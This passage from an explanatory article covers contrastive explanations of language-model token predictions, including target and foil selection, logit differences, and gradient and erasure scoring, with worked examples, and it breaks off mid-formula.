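# Contrastive explanations of why a language model chose one token over another

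## Asking why a model chose one token rather than another

A contrastive explanation of a language model's output answers the question "why this word rather than that one?" by identifying the parts of the prompt that raised the model's score for one next word above its score for a named alternative. Most methods for explaining a model's output address only "why this word?", without comparing the word to an alternative. Philosophers have studied contrastive explanations for decades. Yin and Neubig (2022) adapted them to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* and say they were the first to do so.

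### How a model arrives at its next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and Yin and Neubig used for their main example, has about 50,000. The model replaces each token of the prompt with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The network's layers then combine and transform these lists, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text.

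Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary

Here z(w) is the logit of token w. The divisor Z, called the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution (often the most likely one), appends it to the prompt and runs the calculation again. So a question about why the model produced a particular token concerns one step of this loop.

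Token attribution tries to explain such a step by giving each token of the prompt a number. Yin and Neubig call these numbers saliency scores and write that a higher score means the token "supposedly" contributed more to the output. Some methods blank out a token and measure how the output changes. Others estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's embedding. Researchers usually display the saliency scores by colouring the words of the prompt. But the network has some 50,000 outputs at every step, so researchers have to choose which one to explain. They usually choose the model's score for the token it predicted, taken alone.

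### The "barking" example

Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Yin and Neubig explained this prediction in three ways.

An ordinary attribution method, applied to "barking" alone, usually gives the highest score to the word just before the gap, here "from". This is reasonable, because a verb after "from" normally ends in "-ing", and a model that ignored the word might well have produced "bark" or "barks". But "from" would have supported "crying", "walking" or "eating" just as much, so its score doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over those verbs. Someone asking about that choice probably wanted to know how the word "dog" affected it.

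Yin and Neubig then asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying". The explanation pointed to "dog", which they interpreted as the model using "dog" to favour a verb typical of dogs. When they replaced "crying" with "walking", the explanation pointed to "stop". Dogs both walk and bark, so "dog" does little to help choose between these verbs, but people mostly ask someone to stop a dog from doing something unwelcome, and barking fits that better than walking. The explanation changed with the alternative, even though the prompt and the prediction stayed the same.

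(The scores name only the words. That "stop" matters because of its negative flavour is an interpretation which Yin and Neubig supplied, sensibly enough, and one well-chosen example cannot show that contrast helps in general.)

They argue that an ordinary explanation has to cover too much at once. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative makes one distinction, so a map of the words that mattered shows the evidence for that distinction. A language model picking its next token makes many distinctions at once, such as part of speech, singular or plural, tense, and meaning, and different words in the prompt bear on each. A single map of scores for "barking" combines all this evidence, and the evidence about the word's grammatical form can obscure the subtler evidence about its meaning. Asking why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", which is also an "-ing" verb,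 takes grammatical form out of the question.

### Target, foil and logit difference

In this literature, the target is the token whose choice needs explaining, usually the one the model predicted, and the foil is the specific alternative it is compared with. For a target t and a foil f, a contrastive explanation accounts for the logit difference z(t) − z(f), whereas an ordinary explanation accounts for z(t) alone.

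The logit difference has an exact meaning in terms of probabilities. Both probabilities have the same divisor Z, so it cancels when one divides the other:

p(t) / p(f) = [exp(z(t)) / Z] / [exp(z(f)) / Z] = exp(z(t) − z(f))

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

z(t) − z(f) = log( p(t) / p(f) )

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds of the target against the foil. A difference of 0 means that the two tokens are equally likely. A difference of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1, since exp(1.5) is roughly 4.48, and a negative difference means that the foil was the likelier of the two. (This assumes that the software uses the softmax as it stands. Many programs have a "temperature" setting that divides all the logits by a constant first, and any value other than 1 changes the odds.)

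An example with invented numbers shows the effect of this cancelling. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "barking", 3 for "walking" and 2.5 for "crying". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 63%, 23% and 14%. If we add a fourth token, "eating", also with a logit of 4, the probability of "barking" drops to about 39% and that of "crying" to under 9%, although their logits haven't changed. The odds between them stay at about 4.5 to 1, because the odds between two tokens don't depend on the logits of any other tokens in the vocabulary.

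The logit difference carries no information about how likely either token was. Odds of 4.5 to 1 could mean probabilities of 45% and 10%, or of 0.045% and 0.01%. One can compute an explanation of why a model favoured "purple" over "seventeen" after "Can you stop the dog from", even though neither word had any real chance of appearing. The usefulness of an explanation therefore depends heavily on choosing a sensible foil.

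Explaining a single logit can also mislead, because a logit can change without affecting the model's output probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves every probability unchanged, since the softmax numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. If a word in the prompt raised all 50,000 logits equally, an attribution method applied to z("barking") would assign that word a large contribution to "barking", even though it had no effect on the probabilities. The logit difference avoids this problem because the shift cancels out.

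Using the target's probability instead of its logit gets rid of this problem but leaves the other one, the mixing of evidence, in place. Turning the softmax formula upside down gives

1 / p(t) = 1 + the sum of exp(z(v) − z(t)) over every other token v

Each term in the sum is the odds of one rival against the target. In the three-token example, the terms are 0.37 for "walking" and 0.22 for "crying", and 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.22) gives the 63% probability of "barking". That probability therefore already includes a comparison with every other token in the vocabulary. Asking "why barking?" means asking about some 50,000 contrasts at once, including those with "the", "seventeen" and "barks", while a contrastive question is about only one of them.

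### Lipton's condition

Yin and Neubig took the term "contrastive explanation" from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose essay *Contrastive Explanation* appeared in 1990. Lipton started from the view that explaining an event means giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and most are useless as explanations, as oxygen is for a house fire. Lipton therefore proposed the Difference Condition, which requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to name a causal difference between P and not-Q. The answer must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in "the history of not-Q", the course of events in which Q failed to happen.

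A cause common to both sides therefore does not answer the question. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, gives the example of a house where the plants in front are doing badly and the ones behind are thriving. If the soil is the same in both places but only the plants at the back get steady light, the light explains the contrast and the soil does not, however much plants depend on it. In the "barking" example, "from" is like the soil because it is a cause of "barking" but would have been just as good a cause of "crying".

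In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that we can't explain why one event happened rather than another just by explaining the first and adding that it ruled out the second. If this approach, which he named the exclusion model, were right, whatever explained an event against one incompatible foil would explain it against every other. But an explanation of why Johnson rather than Christie won a race may not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. Perhaps the race took place at high altitude, which suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie. The same objection applies to explaining why a model said "barking" and adding that it could not have said "crying" because only one token can fill the gap. An attribution for "barking" alone is the same whether the reader is asking about "crying" or "walking", yet Yin and Neubig's example suggests that the two questions have different answers.

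Lipton also preferred naming a particular foil to asking "why P rather than not-P?", because there are too many ways for something not to happen. Johnson could have lost to any of the other runners, for all sorts of reasons, so it is hard to say what would have had to be different for him to lose. The question becomes manageable if we specify that he lost to Christie. The sum over 50,000 rivals in the formula for 1 / p(t) is a numerical version of the same difficulty. Lipton's most practical example is a car that belches black smoke. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally, because a complete list of the causes of the smoke would include many things the car needs in order to run at all, and removing one of those would only wreck the engine.

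Lipton's condition does not fit a language model perfectly, though. The garden has two beds whose histories can be compared, but GPT-2 processed one prompt once, and there was no second run in which "crying" came out. Lipton conceded that his account "only works smoothly where we also have two actual instances". He gave the similar case of mercury that rises in a thermometer rather than falling. The rise in temperature clearly made the difference, but there was no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise.

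The question is tractable for a language model because the run in which "barking" wins also produces a logit for "crying", so researchers can measure how each word of the prompt affects both logits. A word that raises both by the same amount doesn't change their difference, and so corresponds to a shared cause. Lipton left open how to handle several differences when some of them work against each other. Subtracting the logits offers one way to do this, since words that favour the target can get positive scores and words that favour the foil can get negative ones. However, the subtraction doesn't establish whether a given set of scores tracks real causes inside the network.

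These maps leave out one part of the philosophical account, which is explanation by absence. People often explain things by what was missing, as when they say the plants died because nobody watered them. Indefinitely many things did not happen, and *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* (Lavelle and Botterill, 2013) slightly amends Lipton's condition to explain why only some of them belong in an explanation. A model might well favour "barking" over "crying" partly because the prompt does not mention a baby. Token attribution scores only the words that are present, so it cannot represent this absence.

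### Other uses of the word "contrastive"

In the sense used so far, a contrastive explanation holds the prompt fixed and compares two possible outputs. Yin and Neubig distinguish this from a counterfactual explanation, which describes how to change the input so that the model becomes more likely to produce the foil. For the "barking" example, a counterfactual explanation might be that replacing "dog" with "baby" would have led to "crying". The two are closely related, since blanking out a word to see how the logit difference changes is itself a small change to the input. But a counterfactual explanation proposes different words instead of scoring the ones already in the prompt.

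*CELL your Model* (2024) uses the term "contrastive explanation" for methods that compare whole responses rather than individual tokens. These methods search for a slight edit to the prompt that would have led the model to give a worse response or one that contradicts the original. They don't need access to logits, because they only send the model prompts and read its replies.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) also cites Lipton but compares the model's internal states on two closely matched prompts, such as "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting one set of states from the other removes most of what the prompts share. Converting the difference into vocabulary scores yields words like "fried" and "delicious" for the "hot dog" prompt.

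## Choosing the token to explain and the foil

Before computing a contrastive score, a researcher has to choose a position in the text, a target token at that position, and a foil to compare it with. The foil is usually the hardest to choose.

### Where foils come from

Minimal pairs give the researcher the most control. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs from it by one word. Yin and Neubig took theirs from BLiMP, a public collection with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. In the pair "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", the prompt is "Katherine can't help", the target is "herself" and the foil is "himself". Under the rules of grammar, "Katherine" is the word in the prompt that should matter, so researchers can check the scores against that expectation.

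But the researcher picks both tokens of a minimal pair, and the model may have ranked another token above both. Some pairs also differ in more than one feature. Replacing "themselves" with "herself" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves" involves gender as well as number. Replacing "waitresses" with "picture" in "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" changes people to an object as well as plural to singular. The scores for such a pair mix evidence about both features, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale.

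An easier foil to find is the model's runner-up, the token with the second-highest logit. Choosing it requires no dataset or human judgement, and it is the token the model was most likely to produce instead. But the two tokens may mean the same thing. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "black" and "Black", for example, and Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, mention "PC" and "computer" as words that could fill the same place in a sentence. Explaining why the model chose one of these over the other would only explain its wording, and most people who ask about a prediction want to know about its meaning.

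Another option is a word that the model often confuses with the target. For their study with human readers, Yin and Neubig looked for pairs in which GPT-2 gives one word a high probability where a Wikipedia text has the other, and vice versa. They found pairs such as "wine" and "grape", "son" and "brother", and "white" and "blue". Researchers can use such a pair to ask the same question about many sentences, because each word is correct in some of them and a believable mistake in the rest. However, the pairs are chosen by an average over a corpus, so the model may give the two words very different probabilities in any one sentence.

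Researchers who already know which distinction interests them can write the foil themselves. Yin and Neubig did this for a model that translates English into French. For "You cannot bring your dog here", the model chose "votre", the polite word for "your". An ordinary explanation highlighted only words in the English sentence, where "your" has no separate polite form. When the foil was the familiar "ton", the explanation also gave high scores to "Vous" and "pouvez", the polite French words the model had already written.

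If the model has made a mistake, the obvious foil is the correct token. The wrong token is then the target, which reverses the roles the two have in a minimal pair.

Sarti and colleagues studied how earlier sentences affect a translation, and their framework, PECoRe, gets its foil by removing those sentences. Suppose the earlier sentences establish that "they" is feminine, and the model translates a question as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" ("Are they at the hotel?"). Without those sentences, the same model would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?", with the masculine pronoun. But this version has a different word order, so the two translations don't line up token by token. PECoRe therefore makes the run without the earlier sentences start with "Sont-", the text before the pronoun in the first translation. The model then predicts "ils", which becomes the foil for "elles".

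A foil of this kind can be right or wrong. In one of Sarti and colleagues' examples, the model referred to a king and a Madam Elizabeth as "elles". The foil, "ils", was correct, because French uses it for a mixed group. In another example, the model translated "MS" (multiple sclerosis) acceptably both times, as "la maladie" (the illness) with the context and as "la SEP" (the French abbreviation) without it.

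PECoRe also provides two actual runs, one that produced "elles" and one that didn't, which Lipton's account of contrast called for and the "barking" example lacked. In their experiments, Sarti and colleagues explained either the change in one token's probability between the two runs or the shift in the whole probability distribution, rather than the difference between the logits of "elles" and "ils" within a single run. So they can still measure the influence of context when it makes the winning token more likely without changing which token wins.

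### The foil that the asker has in mind

Someone who asks why a model said "barking" usually has an unstated alternative in mind, and the listener can guess it wrong. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) opens with this story and then tests how people work out the missing foil.

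They recruited 200 people in the United States to read 15 short vignettes, three versions each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. The versions differ in who wants cooler air, whether the air conditioning would work better, and whether it is hotter outside than inside. About a quarter of the participants read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant: why Sally and not Frank opened it, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning.

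The other participants judged the same three alternatives without seeing the question. One group said which alternative could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another group learned that she had opened the window and said which alternative was closest to that. The last group also learned this and said which alternative could have happened instead.

Besch and Gerstenberg then compared the groups' answers across all 45 alternatives (three for each vignette). The share of people who chose an alternative as the foil correlated at 0.58 with the share who said it could happen next, 0.62 with the share who called it closest, and 0.82 with the share who said it could have happened instead. The last share alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and all three together accounted for 72%. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people infer the foil by considering what the questioner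 finds surprising once the outcome is known.

The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because no group judged the questioner's surprise. "What could have happened instead?" is also close to a paraphrase of "what is the foil?", so a strong correlation between the two is not very surprising. There were also only five scenarios, and participants chose from three ready-made options in each. Still, expectations formed before the outcome predicted the foil poorly. In a second analysis, which looked at individual choices, they did worse than treating the three options as equally likely.

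The runner-up token is what else the model might have written given the prompt, so it is more like a guess about what comes next than a view formed in hindsight. The analogy is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that a runner-up used as the foil will match the alternative a reader has in mind.

Language models are also unreliable at filling in the missing foil. Besch and Gerstenberg gave four models the same vignettes, drew 50 answers to each question, and compared each model's most frequent foil with the one people chose most often. Llama-3.1-70B matched on 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2 on 10, Mistral-7B on 6 and Qwen2.5-7B on 5, the average expected from guessing among three options. The models' foils were also less closely related to their own judgements of what could have happened instead. Those judgements accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's foil choices, 31% for Llama,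 16% for Mistral and 3% for Qwen. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three judgements predicted any model's foils better than assuming that every option was equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

### Finding the target and foil in a wrong answer

A contrastive explanation applies to a single token position, but a wrong answer on a benchmark can be hundreds of tokens long. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for finding that position and a suitable foil. They collected 926 failures by small models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 series on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH (mathematics problems), EvalPlus (writing code) and GAIA2 (AI agent tasks in simulated apps). The models always output their highest-ranked token, so rerunning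 them gives the same text.

The target is the earliest token at which the output leaves the path to a correct answer. To find it, Tan and colleagues give each failure to four larger language models: GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Each receives the prompt and the output with its tokens numbered, plus the correct answer where there is one, and returns the number of the first bad token with a brief reason. If at least two of the four agree, human annotators check the proposal and correct it when necessary. (Tan and colleagues call this a majority, although two out of four is only half.)

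One IFEval prompt asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, in Shakespearean style and without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The target was the comma, and the foil was "and".

At least two of the four models chose exactly the same token in 56.0% of the MATH cases, 57.4% of the EvalPlus cases and 74.3% of the IFEval cases. When Tan and colleagues counted tokens up to three places apart as agreement, the figures rose to 88.0%, 86.7% and 89.2%. The chance baselines are below 8%. Annotators approved 86% to 97% of the proposals that met the looser standard. Tan and colleagues give no agreement figures for GAIA2, where the inputs average more than 12,000 tokens and the first error is presumably hardest to find.

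Three tokens is a wide margin for this purpose, because a contrastive score explains a single step. If the model went wrong two tokens before the chosen target, the scores may explain how it continued after the error but not why it made the error.

Once they have the target, Tan and colleagues search the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens at the same position for the highest-ranked one that returns the answer to the correct path when it replaces the target. If none of the ten does, they search the top ten of a stronger model from the same series, such as Qwen3-1.7B for a failure by Qwen3-0.6B. In the main text, the foil must actually recover the correct path, but in an appendix it need only "plausibly" lead to a more correct continuation, and the researchers can infer a foil by hand if neither list contains one. A hand-picked foil seems hard to reconcile with the stricter rule.

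Finally, the target's logit must exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the target at least 2.7 times as likely as the foil. Running a model at a different numerical precision can shift the logits by up to about 0.5, so a small gap might not mean anything.

This procedure yielded usable pairs for 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The table gives the share of the original failures that Tan and colleagues excluded at each stage, the share that should remain after those exclusions, and the yield they report.

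| | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output never ended | 17.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 12% |
| No target found | 0% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 5% |
| No valid foil found | 67.3% | 37.7% | 36.8% | 68% |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Left after subtraction | 13.5% | 35.6% | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Reported yield | 20.8% | 40.7% | 19.6% | 17.0% |

The lack of a foil ruled out the most cases on every benchmark except EvalPlus, where Tan and colleagues lost more cases because they couldn't identify the target. The last two rows should match but differ by about 7 percentage points for IFEval and 5 for MATH, with a trivial gap for EvalPlus. Treating each percentage as a share of the cases remaining at that stage, instead of the original total, doesn't work either, since 35.8% of the EvalPlus cases would then have survived. The case counts are also inconsistent, as an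 appendix refers to "all 57 clean failure traces" from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, whereas the reported yields imply about 145. On any of these readings, more than half of the failures drop out.

The strict rule probably doesn't exclude cases at random. If a small model cannot do the arithmetic in a problem, giving it one correct token won't fix the answer, so the rule excludes the case. The rule tends to keep failures in which the model chose one wrong token and could have continued correctly from the right one. Conclusions about why models make errors therefore apply mainly to failures of that kind.

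### How much the choice of foil matters

In the "barking" example, changing the foil from "crying" to "walking" moved the explanation from "dog" to "stop". Tan and colleagues found explanations to be much more stable. For each of 12 randomly chosen failures, they made three more pairs with other plausible foils. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most supported the target were the same as with the original foil. By chance, two sets of ten tokens from a 54-token prompt, the average length in IFEval, would share about two.

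These results are compatible, as a little algebra shows. For a target t and two foils f1 and f2,

[z(t) − z(f1)] − [z(t) − z(f2)] = z(f2) − z(f1)

When two questions share a target but have different foils, the target's logit cancels out and the questions differ only by the logit difference between the foils. A prompt word's score should therefore change from one question to the other only if the word affects one foil's logit more than the other's.

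Suppose a method could divide each logit into contributions from the words of the prompt, and gave these invented numbers:

| Word in the prompt | "barking" | "crying" | "sobbing" | "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "dog" | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| "from" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With "crying" as the foil, "dog" gets 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 and "stop" gets only 0.1. With "sobbing", they get 1.3 and 0.2. With "walking", "dog" falls to 0.1 and "stop" rises to 0.8. "From" gets zero with all three foils. The words in the prompt affect "crying" and "sobbing" about equally, so either foil gives nearly the same explanation, but a researcher who picks "walking" is asking a different question.

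We should therefore expect stable scores when the foils are different ways of avoiding the same mistake. In the Shakespearean itinerary, almost any word in place of the comma would have obeyed the instruction, so the words "not allowed to use any commas" apply to all the foils in much the same way. The scores should change when the foils differ from the target in different respects, as "crying" and "walking" do. Yin and Neubig saw a similar pattern when they grouped foils by their explanations. For the target "black", colours fell into one group and nationalities into another.

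The test by Tan and colleagues is also fairly lenient. It covers 12 cases and ignores the order and size of the scores. It counts only the tokens that supported the target, which was the same in every comparison. It leaves out the tokens that supported the foil, which seem more likely to change when the foil does. A high overlap could even be a bad sign, if the scores for the target are so large that subtracting the foil hardly affects them. To rule this out, one would also want to try foils of a clearly different kind and check that the explanation changes.

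### Foils longer than one token

We have so far assumed that the target and the foil are single tokens, but tokens often don't match whole words. Yin and Neubig's lists of foils include "doesn" and "isn", which are fragments of "doesn't" and "isn't". In one of Tan and colleagues' coding examples, the target is "(a" and the foil is "(min", so each token combines an opening bracket with the text after it.

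If the target and foil are each several tokens long and start with different tokens, the simplest solution is to compare those first tokens and ignore the rest. Tan and colleagues locate errors this way in GAIA2. When a wrong action, such as a call to the wrong tool, spans several tokens, their instructions are to pick the first one. The logit difference keeps its exact meaning, but it applies only to the first tokens. A token like "un" could begin hundreds of words, so its logit doesn't measure how strongly the model favoured the particular word the researcher had in mind.

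If the target and the foil start with the same token, the logit difference at that position is zero, so there is nothing to compare. The researcher has to compare them at the first position where they differ and treat the shared beginning as part of the prompt. PECoRe does this with "Sont-". In a similar mathematical example from Tan and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately "1.4", and then added "0" where "1" would have been right, so the contrast is between those two digits. This approach can't explain the shared part, such as why the French question began with its verb. The shared tokens also receive scores, alongside the words of the original prompt.

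A third possibility is to score the whole phrase. *DeltaTrace* (2026) does this by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the preceding tokens in place. *DeltaTrace* uses the sum to compare a single phrase under two versions of a prompt, but the same sum can compare a target phrase T with a foil phrase F:

log( p(T) / p(F) ) = [sum of log p(t_k | prompt, t_1 … t_(k−1))] − [sum of log p(f_k | prompt, f_1 … f_(k−1))]

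Here t_k and f_k are the k-th tokens of the two phrases. When each phrase is a single token, this is the ordinary logit difference. Any tokens the phrases share at the beginning cancel out. After the phrases diverge, the model is continuing two different texts, and each step has its own normaliser Z. These normalisers don't cancel, so the explanation also depends partly on the rest of the vocabulary. Scoring the foil also takes a separate run of the model.

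Length causes a further problem, because each extra token multiplies the phrase's probability by a number no greater than 1. Suppose the target is a single token with a probability of 20%, and the foil is two tokens with probabilities of 20% and 50%. The first tokens are equally likely, but the whole foil has a probability of 10%, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the target. Dividing each phrase's summed log probability by its number of tokens would reduce this penalty, but the difference between the two averages would no longer be the logarithm of the odds between the phrases.

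Some errors build up over several steps of reasoning, so no single token is the mistake. Tan and colleagues leave these errors to future work and suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps. But to compare whole phrases, the researcher must still know where the two texts diverge.

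## Computing contrastive scores with gradients and erasure

After choosing a target and a foil for the same position, a researcher can score the words of the prompt. Yin and Neubig took three existing methods that explain a single output and adapted each to explain the difference between two outputs. Two of the methods use gradients, and the third blanks out words.

### The three formulas

If x_i is the embedding of token i, the gradient of a logit with respect to x_i is a list of numbers of the same length. Each number is the rate at which the logit changes as the corresponding number in the embedding increases. Let g_t(i) be the gradient of the target's logit and g_f(i) the gradient of the foil's.

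The gradient norm adds up the entries, ignoring their signs:

ordinary: ‖g_t(i)‖

contrastive: ‖g_t(i) − g_f(i)‖

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, which is a dot product:

ordinary: g_t(i) · x_i

contrastive: (g_t(i) − g_f(i)) · x_i

Erasure uses no gradients. The researcher replaces the embedding of token i with zeros and runs the model again. If z′ is a logit from this second run, the scores are

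ordinary: z(t) − z′(t)

contrastive: [z(t) − z′(t)] − [z(f) − z′(f)]

The contrastive formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as [z(t) − z(f)] − [z′(t) − z′(f)], which is the logit difference with the input token in place minus the logit difference without it.

Gradient × input estimates the effect of erasing a token. Erasing the token moves its embedding from x_i to zero, and if the logit changed at a constant rate along the way, it would fall by exactly g_t(i) · x_i. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in the embedding in any direction, rather than the effect of erasing the token.

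An embedding of two numbers is enough to show the difference, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Suppose a word has the embedding (0.5, −1), and the gradients are (3, 1) for the target and (1, 2) for the foil. Subtracting the foil's gradient from the target's gives (2, −1). The contrastive gradient × input score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and the contrastive norm is 2 + 1 = 3. If the embedding were (−0.5, 1) and the gradients stayed the same, the norm would still be 3, but gradient × input would be −2, so the word would favour the foil.

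A large norm therefore shows that the choice between the two tokens is sensitive to a word, but it doesn't show which token the word supports. Yin and Neubig write that the contrastive norm measures how much a word makes the target more probable and the foil less probable, but that describes a signed score. They later left both versions of the norm out of their study with human readers because the norm doesn't indicate direction.

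### A worked example

The verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", because the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun is singular and might pull a model towards "is". The table gives invented logits for the two verbs, first for the full prompt and then with one word blanked out at a time. (It leaves out the two uses of "the".)

| Word blanked out | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Ordinary score for "are" | Contrastive score, "are" over "is" |
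|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.0 | 10.5 | | |
| "keys" | 10.2 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| "cabinet" | 11.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| "to" | 9.0 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

"To" has the highest ordinary score, because erasing it lowers the logit of "are" by 3.0. But erasing it also lowers the logit of "is" by 2.9, so "to" has almost no effect on the choice between them. "Keys" has the highest contrastive score. "Cabinet" has a positive ordinary score because it raises the logit of "are", the correct verb, by 1.0, but its contrastive score is negative because it raises the logit of "is" by 1.5.

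A contrastive erasure score can also be expressed as a change in odds. With the full prompt, the logit difference is 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1 for "are". Without "keys", it is −0.8, or about 2.2 to 1 for "is". Including "keys" therefore multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by exp(2.3), or about 10. "Cabinet" multiplies them by about 0.6 and "to" by about 1.1.

A positive score means that the word raised the target's logit relative to the foil's, not necessarily that it made the target more likely. The score of 2.3 for "keys" comes from raising "are" by 1.8 and lowering "is" by 0.5. A word that lowered both logits would also get a positive score if it lowered the foil's by more. A score near zero can mean that the word affected both tokens equally, as "to" did, or that it affected neither. The separate scores for the target and the foil distinguish these cases.

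### Subtracting, swapping and chaining

For erasure, the contrastive score is by definition the target's ordinary score minus the foil's. The same is true of gradient × input, because the dot product can be taken before or after the subtraction:

(g_t(i) − g_f(i)) · x_i = g_t(i) · x_i − g_f(i) · x_i

A contrastive map for either method is therefore one ordinary map subtracted from another. Write S_t(i) for the ordinary score and S(t over f) for the contrastive one. Two further rules follow:

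S(f over t) = −S(t over f)

S(a over b) + S(b over c) = S(a over c)

The first rule says that swapping the target and the foil only flips the signs. Asking why the model preferred "is" to "are" would give "keys" −2.3 and "cabinet" 0.5. The second lets a researcher work out new comparisons from old ones. If "keys" scored 2.3 for "are" over "is" and 0.2 for "is" over "was", it must score 2.5 for "are" over "was". Ten candidate tokens make 45 pairs, but nine maps against a single reference token are enough to recover all of them. (These rules apply to the raw scores. They generally fail if the software first rescales each map, for example so that its scores add up to 1.)

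None of these rules holds for the norm. In the two-number example, the target's norm is 3 + 1 = 4 and the foil's is 1 + 2 = 3. Subtracting them gives 1, but the contrastive norm is 3. Swapping the tokens leaves the contrastive norm at 3 instead of changing it to −3. Chaining also fails, because adding the norms for "target over foil" and "foil over target" gives 6, but comparing the target with itself must give 0.

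### The foil inside an ordinary explanation

Since a token's probability reflects its odds against every other token, an ordinary explanation of its log-probability contains contrasts with all of them. The log-probability of the target is

log p(t) = z(t) − log Z

where Z is the sum of exp(z(v)) over the vocabulary. If one logit z(v) rises slightly, log Z rises at the rate exp(z(v)) / Z, which is p(v). The gradient of log Z is therefore the average of all the tokens' gradients, weighted by their probabilities, and the gradient × input score for log p(t) is

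S_t(i) − [sum of p(v) × S_v(i) over every token v]

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals

sum of p(v) × S(t over v) over every token v

So the ordinary score is the probability-weighted average of the target's contrasts with every token in the vocabulary, including the target itself, for which the contrast is zero. The score's implicit foil is roughly any other token the model might have produced.

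To illustrate the effect, we can treat the previous section's invented figures for "barking" as gradient × input scores and use the earlier three-token vocabulary, in which "barking" had a probability of 63%, "walking" 23% and "crying" 14%. For "dog", the average is 0.14 × 1.2 + 0.23 × 0.1, or about 0.19.

| Word in the prompt | Logit of "barking" | Log-probability of "barking" | "Barking" over "crying" | "Barking" over "walking" |
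|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "dog" | 1.5 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| "from" | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-probability column gives "stop" and "dog" almost equal scores because it combines two questions, one answered by "stop" and the other by "dog". "From" gets zero because every token in this small vocabulary is an "-ing" verb. A real vocabulary also contains tokens such as "bark" and "the", but the score weights each token by its probability given the full prompt, so very unlikely tokens contribute little.

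The scores for the logit alone are quite different, with "from" in first place. They have no implicit foil, since nothing is subtracted from S_t(i). Comparing contrastive scores with single-logit scores might therefore overstate the benefit of naming a foil, because some of the improvement could come from just switching to log-probabilities.

With only two possible outcomes, the sum has one term left:

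score for log p(t) = p(f) × S(t over f)

The factor p(f) is the same for every word of the prompt, so the ordinary and contrastive maps are proportional and give the words the same ranking and signs. This fits Yin and Neubig's argument that contrast matters more for language models than for a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

Erasure has a similar rule, but with a different kind of average. Substituting the contrastive erasure scores into the formula for p(t) gives

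log p(t) − log p′(t) = log [sum of p(v) × exp(S(t over v)) over every token v]

where p′ is the probability in the run with the word blanked out. The exponential gives large contrasts much more weight. If a word has almost eliminated a rival, removing the word brings the rival back, and the score includes that effect even though the rival's present probability is tiny. An ordinary erasure score for "from" could therefore be high even on log-probabilities, because without "from" the model might well turn to words that aren't "-ing" verbs.

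### Differences of probabilities

A researcher can also subtract the two tokens' probabilities instead of their logits. This looks like a minor choice but gives a different quantity. Let A_t(i) and A_f(i) be the gradient × input scores for log p(t) and log p(f). Their difference is the contrastive score, because log Z cancels:

A_t(i) − A_f(i) = S(t over f)

A probability changes at a rate equal to its own value times the rate at which its logarithm changes, so the score for p(t) − p(f) is

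p(t) × A_t(i) − p(f) × A_f(i)

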